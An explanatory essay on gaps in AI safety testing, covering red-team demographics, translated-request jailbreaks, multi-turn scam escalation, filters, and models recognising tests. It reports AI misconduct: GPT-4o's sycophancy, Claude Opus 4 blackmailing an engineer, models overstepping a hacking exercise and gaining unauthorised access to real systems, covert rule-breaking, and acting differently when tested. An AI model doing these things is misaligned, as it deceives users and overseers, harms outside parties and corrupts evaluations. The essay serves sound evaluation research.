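The harms, languages and settings that are present in deployment but absent from the tests make up the coverage gap. If u is the share of conversations that fall in the gap,

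overall harm rate = (1 − u) × rate in tested conversations + u × rate in untested conversations

Suppose the tests cover 90% of the insurer's conversations and find a harm rate of 0.1%, while the rate in the untested 10% is 5%. The overall rate is then 0.59%, nearly six times the measured rate. Asking more questions of the same kinds would make the 0.1% estimate more precise but would not reduce the error caused by leaving out the other 10%.

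*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) argues that other fields have made this mistake. Academic cryptographers spent about two decades checking the mathematics of secure systems, but when Ross Anderson surveyed cash machine fraud in 1993, he found that almost all of it came from faulty implementation and exploitable human procedures. Manufacturers of pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood, calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people. A 2020 study found that the devices gave normal readings despite dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. These cases show that a gap in testing can persist for decades even in a field with careful people, but they do not show how large the gap is for language models.

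The argument also applies when a language model writes the tests, because the model's default topics come from its training data and instructions. When Ayad and colleagues generated tests of political bias without naming a country, the scenarios reflected the American divide between conservatives and progressives. Religion and colonial history appeared once they named countries outside the West. The model could write about these subjects, but the researchers first had to think of naming those countries.

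Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) built tests for ten African languages in *AfriGuard* and tried several models as scenario writers. Some lacked up-to-date knowledge of particular countries, and safety training sometimes stopped them from writing about sensitive topics. The team chose xAI's Grok 3 and gave it a country and a category of harm each time. Three native speakers from the country then rated every scenario for plausibility and cultural authenticity. This process can remove bad scenarios, but raters who see only Grok's scenarios have no occasion to point out missing ones.

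### Who the human testers were

The attacks that Anthropic released in 2022 with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* came from 324 crowdworkers, all in the United States. About 50 of them produced roughly 80% of the attacks, or about 600 each. Some reused a template to save time, asking for an insulting term for one group after another. Of the 115 who completed a survey, 82% were white, about two thirds had a degree (compared with a third of the US population), and none were under 25.

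The testers missed some obvious attacks. The researchers saw no attempt to obtain malicious code, even though the target models had been trained partly on Python code. Anthropic's staff, testing informally, got one kind of model to produce offensive text by asking it to play a malevolent character, but they found no such attack in the released data.

The workers' backgrounds are one possible explanation for these omissions, but there are others. The instructions asked them to get the model to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", which doesn't suggest asking it to write software. Workers on the main platform were also paid by the task, so they had a reason to keep using whatever attacks were quick. The survey was anonymous, and the researchers couldn't connect anyone's background to the attacks that person made.

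More recent evidence on who does this work is limited. *Organization Matters* (2025) interviewed 17 people involved in red teaming in China, more than half of whom had been doing it for less than a year. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* cites research suggesting that most employees who do red teaming have limited knowledge of linguistics, culture, history, law or ethics, and that most testing is still in English.

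Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, compared what testers try with what goes wrong for users. They took dialogues from Anthropic's data, from a public red-teaming event at the hacker conference DEF CON, and from their own exercise at Google DeepMind. They added real conversations that users had flagged because the model did something undesirable, and sorted everything into 20 clusters by content. Two of the clusters were common among users and almost absent from the tests:

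| Source of dialogues | Number | Advice and recommendations | Image analysis and software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations that users flagged | 3,165 | 30% | 13% |
| Anthropic's testers | 3,767 | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| DEF CON | 3,883 | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| STAR | 3,976 | 1.3% | 0% |

Part of this difference is deliberate. The STAR testers had instructions to try to break particular rules, including those on hate speech and stereotypes, and they could not upload files. Users may also flag a reply that is useless but harmless. Even so, three large exercises hardly covered advice, which is what the insurer's members want from the chatbot.

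### Who judges the answers

A tester's background also affects what she counts as a failure. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot. After discarding 19 careless raters, they compared the majority verdict of the remaining 104 with that of a safety expert. In 30% of the conversations (about 105), the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe". The reverse happened in 4%.

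Most tests use only a few raters, so the result depends partly on who is picked. Suppose 40% of a population would call a reply unsafe. The majority view is "safe", but if the tester picks three people at random, there is a 35% chance that at least two will say "unsafe". She would then record a firm verdict of "unsafe", with no sign that people were divided. Using more raters would make the result depend less on chance, but people would still disagree. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to separate sincere disagreement from carelessness or a badly designed task.

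In STAR, Weidinger and colleagues tested whether it helps to have members of the targeted group judge the conversations. A program wrote the instructions for each attack by combining up to five settings, such as the rule to break, how hard to push, and the race and gender of the group to target. The 225 participants held 8,360 conversations with the model. Annotators from the targeted group judged most of the conversations about hate speech and stereotypes, and annotators from outside it judged the rest. When two annotators differed widely, a third read their reasons and gave another verdict.

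Annotators from the targeted group found a violation in 45% of cases. For annotators outside the group, the paper gives 30% in its text and 39% in a table. The second figure is more plausible, because the same table gives outsiders a rate of 41% for each of the two rules. Most of the difference between the groups came from hate speech, where the rate was 50% for the targeted group and 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes, the rates were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

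Annotators who belonged to the group also objected more often to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive statement. So an insurer that replaced one set of annotators with the other would catch some new failures but miss some that the first set had caught.

In STAR, matching attackers to the group they targeted made no significant difference to how often they succeeded. The instructions told every attacker which rule to break and which group to target, so the experiment measured how well people search within a category they have been given. It didn't test whether members of a group are better at thinking of missing categories, so the result is weaker evidence against the argument from perspective than it appears.

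### Judgements from twelve countries

STAR used only English and considered only two demographic characteristics, race and gender. CuBEs (Ayad and colleagues, 2026), which extends Anthropic's four-stage testing tool Bloom, covers a wider range of users, from the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Australia, India, Pakistan, the Philippines, Egypt, Nigeria and Uganda. It tests six behaviours: political bias, implicit stereotyping, encouragement of delusions, resistance to being shut down, a model's preference for its own work, and covert sabotage on instruction.

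They first checked whether people in these countries agree on what counts as each behaviour. They wrote 11 questions about borderline cases, such as whether helping with a practical task validates the belief behind it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned the questions into short scenes set in each country. In a Filipino scene, a user attributes an illness to *usog*, a folk explanation. The AI rejects this and names medical causes, but agrees to keep a log for a doctor of both the symptoms and the visit that the user blames. Five annotators per country, 60 in all, each judged whether the AI showed the behaviour in 31 scenes, answering "yes", "partially" or "no", which gave 1,860 labels.

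The majority answer was the same in all 12 countries for only one of the 11 questions. Ayad and colleagues report that four questions drew opposite answers. However, according to a caption in their paper, all three possible answers appeared among the countries' majority answers on eight questions, which implies that at least eight drew opposite answers. Annotators in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria were stricter than those in the other countries about scenes that invoked a stereotype.

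These results are weaker evidence of national differences than they appear. Annotators within a country often disagreed with one another. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.28 overall and ranged from 0.10 in France to 0.54 in Nigeria. With only five people per country, that much disagreement can produce differences between countries by chance, even if national opinion is identical everywhere. If 60% of people in every country would answer "yes" to a question and 40% "no", a panel of five would still return a majority of "no" 32% of the time, and all 12 panels would agree only about 1% of the time.

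The annotators also judged different texts, because Claude wrote separate scenes for each country. If the Pakistani scene contained a blunter stereotype than the French one, the Pakistani annotators would look stricter even if they weren't. Claude also wrote a justification for each possible answer, which may have influenced the annotators' choices. A better test would give everyone some of the same scenes.

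In the main experiment, Ayad and colleagues tested 13 models in scenarios set in the 12 countries and in scenarios with no cultural context. They ran nine conversations for each combination of model, behaviour and setting, and Gemini 3 Flash scored each conversation on Bloom's scale of 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. The largest change was in Claude Sonnet 4.5's score for political bias, which fell from 8.78 without cultural context to an average of 2.72 with it, with a low of 1.2 in the Egyptian scenarios. Some scores rose when cultural context was added. Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, went from 4.67 to 8.31 for sabotage.

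Claude's result is the most extreme of 78 combinations of model and behaviour. For 64 of the 78, the 95% confidence interval for the change includes zero, so nine conversations without cultural context were too few to establish a difference. The other 14 are more than the about four that chance alone would produce.

The cause of the changes is harder to establish because the model that wrote the scenarios gave the target models different requests for different countries. On political bias, 11 of the 13 models scored higher without cultural context. One explanation is that American partisan topics draw out political opinions more readily. In that case, Claude would respond the same way to an Egyptian and an American who made the same request. To find out, a tester would have to keep the request fixed and change only the user's country.

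An insurer in Egypt may not need to know why a model behaves differently when asked Egyptian questions. Its members will ask such questions, so if the behaviour does differ, a test without them is a poor guide. But this holds only if the test scenarios resemble what Egyptians ask, and there is limited evidence that they do. The test was entirely in English, which earlier research suggests pushes models towards American values. Gemini 3 Flash, the judge, matched the annotators' majority answer only 68% of the time, and judge models in general varied less between countries than people did. Ayad and colleagues also warn against treating a country as a single culture, since its people differ by class, religion, gender and ethnicity.

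### Other languages

Gaikwad tested how a model responds to the same request in different languages. He machine-translated 100 harmful requests from HarmBench into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. He sent all the versions to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model released in 2024, and used an even smaller model to label the replies as safe or unsafe. He excluded 25 requests for copyrighted text from the results because the model could reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent ones in Yoruba, a failure unrelated to safety.

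On the other 75 requests, the judge found no unsafe replies in English and 35 among the 375 replies in the other languages (9.3%). The number per language ranged from five in Tagalog to eight each in Swahili and Bengali.

The 375 replies aren't independent, because they answer the same 75 requests translated five times, but Gaikwad's main statistical test treats them as independent. It is safer to compare English with one language at a time. Five requests drew an unsafe reply in Tagalog but not in English. If language made no difference, each of the five would have been as likely to fail in English instead, and the chance of all five failing in Tagalog would be 1 in 32. For Swahili and Bengali, with eight such requests each, the chance is 1 in 256, so the differences probably aren't due to luck.

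The difference between English and the other languages could still be due to errors by the labelling model. If it wrongly flagged 9% of harmless replies in other languages and none in English, the results would look the same. No native speaker checked the labels, and Gaikwad notes that a 24% rate in Yoruba on one set of requests rests on six of them. He suggests treating his figures as a lower bound because translation removes local meaning, but this would be justified only if the labelling model's errors were small. His description of the experiment as an existence proof is better supported, but it still requires at least some of the flagged replies to be harmful.

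A translated list also contains the same harms as the original, so the probe can reveal a neglected language but not a harm that nobody compiling HarmBench thought of.

A model's weak grasp of a language can also make it look safer. When Azime and colleagues sent models unsafe requests in African languages, the replies were often too poorly worded to help, and they resembled refusals only by accident. A tester who counts only dangerous instructions would score these replies as safe, but under the insurer's rule a garbled reply about chest pain fails, just as a refusal does.

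Another way to widen the tests is to start with questions from people who live where the model will be used. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) drew on a Google project in which 155 experts, including health workers, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders, in six African countries wrote 8,091 questions intended to expose harmful behaviour. Abdullahi and colleagues took some of the English questions and had GPT-5 write five to eight rules for answering each. Other models wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them. Google Translate then translated everything into African languages.

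The test is for guard models, which check conversations for violations, so it concerns the judge more than the chatbot. The researchers scored them with F1, which is high only if a model catches most violations and raises few false alarms (100 is perfect). These are four of the 15 models they tested:

| Model | Everything in English | Conversation in an African language, rules in English | Everything in an African language |
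|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

Abdullahi and colleagues conclude that English-centred benchmarks overstate safety in other languages, and the scores support this for most of the models. However, the English conversations were about the same African situations, and several models scored above 95 on them. These models could apply the relevant rules to an unfamiliar setting when somebody had written the rules down. Their scores fell when the language changed, though translation errors may account for some of the fall. Four native speakers reviewed 20 examples each, and the team used their judgements to set a quality threshold for all the languages.

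The team dropped one language, Tumbuka, because it fell so far below the threshold. This was reasonable, since scores based on bad translations would have meant little. But it also shows how a project designed to close a gap can leave part of it open, because the languages that software handles worst are also the hardest to test with it.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, ChatGPT became noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this to an update of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and describes the checks the update had passed.

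OpenAI's automated tests, including those of behaviour, "generally looked good", and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users and some high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before release, said the new version's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It went ahead because of the trial users' reactions, completed the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. It began a full rollback to the previous version on Monday.

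OpenAI knew about sycophancy but had no test for it that a new version had to pass. Its staff had discussed the behaviour in GPT-4o for some time, its published guidelines discouraged it, and its researchers were studying related problems.

More representative testers would not necessarily have helped either. The people in the trial were ordinary users, and the measures OpenAI took from them, such as thumbs up and thumbs down, can favour agreeable answers. The company thinks training on the same kind of feedback probably contributed to the problem. The expert testers came closest to noticing it, but they had only a vague impression, and the numbers were favourable.

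OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a release even when the evidence is only qualitative, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier. A gap in test coverage can therefore widen while the model and its tests stay the same, because users find new uses for the product. OpenAI's account contains no test scores, so outsiders can't tell how strong the early signs were.

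### How much automation, incident reports and diverse teams can do

Automated red teaming finds more vulnerabilities than people do on several standard benchmarks, and works faster and more cheaply. Gaikwad accepts these results but considers them inconclusive, because a benchmark measures how well an attacker searches a list of categories that the benchmark's developers fixed in advance. He would separately measure how efficiently a method searches that list and how quickly it adds new categories.

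Gaikwad's distinction is useful, but he goes too far in suggesting that automation can't extend the list. A language model is trained on text about many more places than any tester has visited, and a tester can ask it which harms she has missed. Gaikwad says he would be refuted if an automated attacker, confined to an English-centred list, discovered harms specific to other settings as often as people from those settings do. Nobody appears to have run this comparison. The experience with Grok 3 and African scenarios suggests that models can fill in a category once people have supplied the country and the heading, but it doesn't show that they can find the heading unaided.

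Incidents after release are the other main source of new categories. The GPT-4o incident revealed sycophancy as a category within days, and the company added it to its tests. Gaikwad also notes that his 9.3% is far below the 79% rate at which other researchers broke GPT-4's safeguards in 2023 using less common languages. He thinks developers may have learned from the earlier failures. That is possible, but the two studies used different models and methods, so comparing their results can't establish a trend.

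This remedy depends on somebody reporting the incident. According to Gaikwad, public databases of AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news and under-represent harm to remote or marginalised groups. The insurer could face a similar problem if 100 English-speaking members and 100 Tagalog-speaking members received equally harmful replies. If the complaints form is in English, 1 in 10 of the English speakers might complain but only 1 in 100 of the Tagalog speakers, so the insurer would receive ten complaints from English speakers and one from a Tagalog speaker. It would reasonably fix the English problem first, and an even larger share of next year's tests would be in English. Some harms are not reported in any language. For example, a member who gives up a valid claim because the chatbot discouraged her may never learn that it was valid. Even a perfect reporting system would record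 a harm only after somebody had suffered it.

Testers from different backgrounds can be useful to a team without representing their cultures. Critics of diverse teams can point to much of the evidence above. Matched attackers in STAR did no better than others, the raters in DICES disagreed a great deal, and the five annotators who stood for France in CuBEs barely agreed among themselves. A team with one member from each region would have blind spots of its own, and might be worse than a homogeneous team if everybody relied on the Nigerian member to find every harm specific to Nigeria. Even so, one tester can add a category by knowing of a single harm that the others missed. Five people are a reasonable number for finding such harms, but far too few to estimate how common a harm is or how many people would object to it, which requires a proper sample.

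### Widening the tests

The insurer's tester can start with membership records, which should show what languages the chatbot's users speak and roughly how old they are, and recruit testers and raters to match. Small language groups need more questions than their share of the membership would give them. If 2% of members write in Tagalog, a proportional test of 1,000 questions includes only 20 in Tagalog, and 20 clean replies are compatible with a harm rate of up to 14%. With 300 clean replies the bound falls to 1%, if the questions are independent. She can set a minimum number of questions for each language, then weight the results by membership to estimate the overall rate.

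The tester should also record who took part in the testing. Weidinger and colleagues found that very few red-teaming reports document the demographics of the people who judged the answers. A useful record would cover each person's languages and relevant expertise, how many tests they contributed, and what they were asked to look for. Anthropic published such details, so readers can see how few people produced most of its data. If the record also links each test to the person who wrote it, without naming them, the tester can check whether people with different backgrounds found different failures, which Anthropic's researchers couldn't do.

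The results should come with a list of what the tests left out. Gaikwad proposes that every benchmark state which languages, jurisdictions and settings it does and doesn't represent. The insurer's list might note that all tests were typed in English or Spanish, that 2% of members write in Tagalog, and that nobody tested conversations in which someone writes on behalf of a relative. The list can include only omissions that somebody has noticed, but the share of conversations each one affects is often easy to estimate and can go into the formula for the overall rate.

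To find harms that nobody has thought to test for, the tester needs people who can change the categories of harm as well as add examples to them. Nurses on the insurer's telephone line, patients' groups and interpreters could propose harms before testing starts, and raters could have a box for replies that seem wrong but break no rule. Anthropic's reviewers used the label "Other" often enough for the researchers to conclude that a fixed set of labels is unlikely to be complete. Somebody then has to read these suggestions and comments and have the authority to turn them into tests, or to delay a release while that happens. OpenAI's expert testers could report that GPT-4o felt slightly off, but no procedure required anyone to find out why.

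## How a tested model differs from the same model in use

Even if the insurer's tester covers every language and harm on her list, her results may not apply to members, because members don't use the chatbot under test conditions. Their messages differ from hers, and their conversations may be longer. The product also adds its own instructions and filters to the model. The model may also detect that her questions are a test and answer them differently. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, who says it is "very difficult" to learn much from such results about any setting other than the one tested.

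### Test prompts and real messages

Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two standard lists of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur measured similarity both by the words that two texts share and by their embeddings. On both measures, prompts within the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Their average similarity to one another was 0.18 on words and 0.19 on embeddings, compared with 0.057 and 0.055 with the real queries.

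Some of this gap is unsurprising because people ask chatbots about everything from recipes to tax. Two real queries may have just as little in common, but Kaur gives no figure for how similar they are. However, two other measures that compare whole collections instead of pairs also showed a difference between the benchmarks and real queries. On these measures, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from ordinary use, so a model that does well on both still hasn't been tested on a representative sample of ordinary queries.

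A clean result on one set of inputs places no limit on the harm rate for another. Let Q be the distribution of test inputs and P the distribution of real ones. Suppose the model answers harmfully exactly when an input belongs to some group A. The harm rate is then Q(A) in the test and P(A) in use. Q(A) can be arbitrarily close to 0 while P(A) is close to 1, so a model can pass almost every test and still answer almost every real input harmfully.

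For the insurer, A might be messages that someone writes on behalf of a relative. If only 1 test in 100,000 is of this kind, a run of 3,000 tests has a 97% chance of including none. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.1% on the harm rate. But if 10% of members' messages are of this kind, the harm rate in use is 10%.

To conclude anything about members, the tester needs a linking assumption, which is a claim that connects P with Q. For example, she might assume that no kind of message is more than c times as common in use as in her tests. It follows that

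harm rate in use ≤ c × harm rate in the tests

If c is 10, her 3,000 clean replies support a bound of 1% for members instead of 0.1%. She can use the chatbot's logs to check the assumption for each kind of message she has thought of. But if her tests leave out a kind of message, no value of c is large enough.

Kaur cautions that the 9,089 queries represent ordinary use, while a deployed model also receives deliberate attacks. A benchmark of harmful requests could differ greatly from ordinary traffic but closely resemble hostile traffic, as its designers intended. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would show whether it does, and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

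Prompts in use can also differ from test prompts in small ways that change how a model responds. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), two models refused more than 95% of a fixed set of prompts. When the researchers varied the prompts, human reviewers confirmed 19 cases in which a model went from refusing to complying. These cases contradicted six of the nine documented safety claims that the researchers could test by checking whether a model refused.

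A simple way to check whether test inputs differ from real ones is to mix the tests with logged messages and ask a colleague to sort them. If the colleague can easily tell which messages came from users, the model may be able to as well. The obvious remedy is to build the tests from the logs.

### What the product adds

Besides its standing instructions and filter, the insurer's product may use retrieval, looking up documents and passing them to the model with the member's question. Each of these can make the chatbot's answers safer or more harmful. An instruction to mention the emergency number makes the chatbot safer, but an instruction to keep replies short and reassuring may make it less safe. If retrieval supplies an old leaflet that recommends a routine appointment for chest discomfort, the model may repeat advice it would not otherwise give.

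Anthropic's 2026 products Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 show how much filters matter. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* explains that without its safeguards, Fable would be as good at hacking as Mythos, which Anthropic had decided not to release to the general public. Thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* says the later versions are also a single model, and differ only in that Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity.

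The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic ships with models like Fable 5 were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

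That rate of about one in five describes a model with internet access and without its filters. A Fable user can't infer from it how often the product would do the same, because the filters might have stopped the exercise at the start. The rate is still useful to Anthropic, which needs to know what would happen if the filters failed. Harmless questions can also trigger the filters. When Fable 5 came out, asking "What is protein?" was enough to cause a downgrade to a weaker model.

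Separate tests of a model and its filter may not give the right harm rate for the product that combines them. If the model answers harmfully 2% of the time and the filter catches 95% of harmful answers, multiplying the two failure rates gives a harm rate of 0.1%. This is correct only if the filter also catches 95% of the harmful answers that the model gives in use. It may catch fewer. For example, a polite reply that plays down chest pain may get past both the model and the filter because nothing in it looks dangerous.

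Tools can make a model less safe. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) attributes a loss of safety to tool use in models that accept images as well as text. Tools come with extra instructions, so such a study has to rule out their wording as the cause, a concern the paper discusses. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared scientific agents with the models they were built on. Some agents were less safe than the model alone, and several of the largest increases in attack success came with fewer explicit refusals. Safety fell both in agents that had become better at answering hard science questions and in agents that had become worse, so a developer can't detect the loss from ordinary performance.

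Standing instructions can have a large effect too. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* reports that early versions of the 2025 model would explain how to make explosives or buy stolen identities when given a suitably worded prompt. Anthropic found it had accidentally left out a training dataset meant to prevent this, and says further training mostly suppressed the behaviour. Tests that used only harmless standing instructions could have missed the problem.

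The insurer's tester can see what the product changes by sending the same questions to the bare model and the finished chatbot and comparing the replies. She should also record which component stopped a harmful answer, because the insurer may later change its filter or supplier. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces a safety index for comparing models, separates refusals by the model from refusals by the service customers use to reach it. To draw conclusions about members, she should use the results from the finished chatbot and repeat the test whenever its instructions, documents or tools change.

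### Longer conversations

Many tests send one message and score one reply. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), which recommends ways to improve tests based on the company's own experience, defines a safety evaluation as a measure of whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. It argues that people extract harmful information by gradual escalation, so a model that handles the first message well may go wrong by the fifth (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*).

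Business Standard describes an example from the guide. A user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative, and over several messages the requests turn into a romance scam. Each question may look harmless, but together they suggest that the user is targeting vulnerable people. Anthropic recommends having a second model play the user, as its auditing agents do, and failing the tested model if it responds inappropriately at any point.

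The guide also warns against relying on refusal rates, because turning away a user in crisis is itself a failure. It recommends measuring both how often the model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones.

A conversation counts as failed if any reply in it is harmful, so longer conversations will fail more often even if the model behaves no worse in them. Repeating a single request raises the chance of getting a harmful reply in the same way. If each reply has an independent 2% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 2% in one turn, 5.9% in three, 9.6% in five and 13.2% in seven. A 13% failure rate in seven-turn conversations can therefore be explained by the number of turns alone, but a 30% rate would mean that the later turns are riskier than the first.

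*CompanionSafe* (2026), which tests companion chatbots, allows this comparison. One model plays a user who applies pressure, and the target plays the companion without seeing the purpose of the test or the scoring criteria. The researchers generated 1,300 dialogues from scratch at each of the four lengths in the example above. The judge must also identify the turns in which the harmful behaviour occurred, so a reader can see whether failures cluster near the end.

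Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, simulated scams between pairs of models in English and Chinese and concluded that single-turn tests fail to capture the risks. At the UK AI Security Institute, Mai, Gausen and colleagues worked with law enforcement to build multi-turn tests of romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft (*A multi-turn framework for evaluating AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime scenarios*). A May 2026 study by Cisco, which sells AI security products, reported that single-turn and multi-turn tests rank models differently.

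Long tests cost more to run, so testers usually run fewer of them. Anthropic suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex multi-turn tests and at least 1,000 for simpler single-turn ones. If no item produces a harmful output, the rule of three gives an upper bound on harmful outputs of 3% of conversations with 100 multi-turn items and 0.3% of replies with 1,000 single-turn items. These bounds are not directly comparable, because one is a rate per conversation and the other is a rate per reply.

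The insurer can look up how long its members' conversations usually are. If most end after two messages, it will learn little about typical risk from a 20-turn test, though it may still learn what happens to the few members who keep asking for reassurance.

### How to tell whether a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers measure it in four main ways, and the answers can differ widely.

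The simplest way to find out whether a model can tell a test from real use is to ask it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each was a test or real use. The score was the probability that a model would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92.

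Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used this method on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They also used one monitor to search the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend), and another to search for "metagaming", or reasoning about how the model is overseen.

| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
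|---|---|---|
| A separate GPT-5.2 call, when asked, classified the transcript as a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| The reasoning mentioned an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The reasoning showed metagaming | 0.84% to 76% | 0.12% |

A model that can identify a test when asked doesn't necessarily do so unprompted, which may explain why the figure in the first row is so much higher than the one in the second. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The 5.38% of real conversations that the model misclassified as tests came mostly from users who were informally trying out its abilities or wanted help with school assignments.

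A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has done so, so some researchers examine its internal states. Anthropic has an investigator model with interpretability tools review transcripts from its automated audits, and a judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the system card for Mythos 5.2, in which 43% of that model's transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

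The fourth method is to make the test more realistic and see what changes. Scale's *I'm Afraid I Can't Let You Do That* describes a 2025 test of whether Claude Opus 4 would blackmail a user. In the first version, the company was called "TechCorp", and the model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario seemed to be a test. Changing the names made no difference. After the researchers added unrelated emails and made the incriminating ones subtler, the model's reasoning no longer mentioned a test. This could mean that the model no longer detected the test, or only that it left this out of its reasoning.

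Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that the company has made some tests more realistic by basing them on real internal transcripts, but doesn't intend to rely on realism alone.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

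Recognising a test makes the results misleading only if the model then behaves differently. If a is the share of tests that the model recognises,

measured harm rate = a × rate when aware + (1 − a) × rate when unaware

Suppose the insurer's chatbot recognises 60% of tests, and gives harmful answers 0.5% of the time when it recognises a test and 4% of the time when it doesn't. The tester will measure a rate of 1.9%, less than half the 4% that members would encounter in ordinary use. If the two rates were instead 6% and 1%, she would measure 4%, four times the rate in use. If they were equal, the share of tests the chatbot recognises wouldn't affect the result.

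There is evidence that tests can both understate and overstate how often a model misbehaves in use. In September 2025, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained two OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. In tests, the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. However, the researchers also found causal evidence that models take fewer covert actions when they are aware of being tested, so they couldn't rule out that this awareness explained some of the improvement.

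OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a later result in the opposite direction. Models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. OpenAI suggests that how a model interprets the purpose of a test may help explain this. For example, a model that treats a scenario as a test of skill might proceed despite a warning in order to finish the task. Models that scored better on the tests still tended to do better in use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models.

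The figure for Mythos 5.2 is hard to interpret. By the definition that cheema quotes, a transcript counts only if the model treats the situation as a test and lets this shape a substantive choice, which is a stricter standard than recognising the test. But cheema complains that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in the model's choices. A model might behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or take more risks because it thinks nothing is real.

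Comparing transcripts in which a model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't can't show whether awareness of the test changes its behaviour. The most contrived scenarios may be both the easiest to recognise as tests and the most likely to provoke bad behaviour, so awareness could appear to cause that behaviour even if it had no effect. A better experiment keeps the scenario fixed and changes only whether the model believes it is being tested.

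A model can also mistake real use for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave as if the consequences may be real even when it suspects a test. A model that reliably did so would be safer in such cases, and its test results would be easier to trust.

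### Replaying real conversations

A developer can reduce several of these differences at once by testing a new model on conversations that people had with the old one. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI did this with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They used only conversations from users who allowed it and removed identifying information automatically. They chose random points in these conversations, kept everything up to the user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Other models graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about tools.

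After each release, the researchers ran the same graders on real traffic and compared the results with the forecasts. For kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In the cases where replay could be compared with OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts, replay was right 92% of the time and the standard set 54%. The standard prompts are also real, but OpenAI selected them because they had caused failures before.

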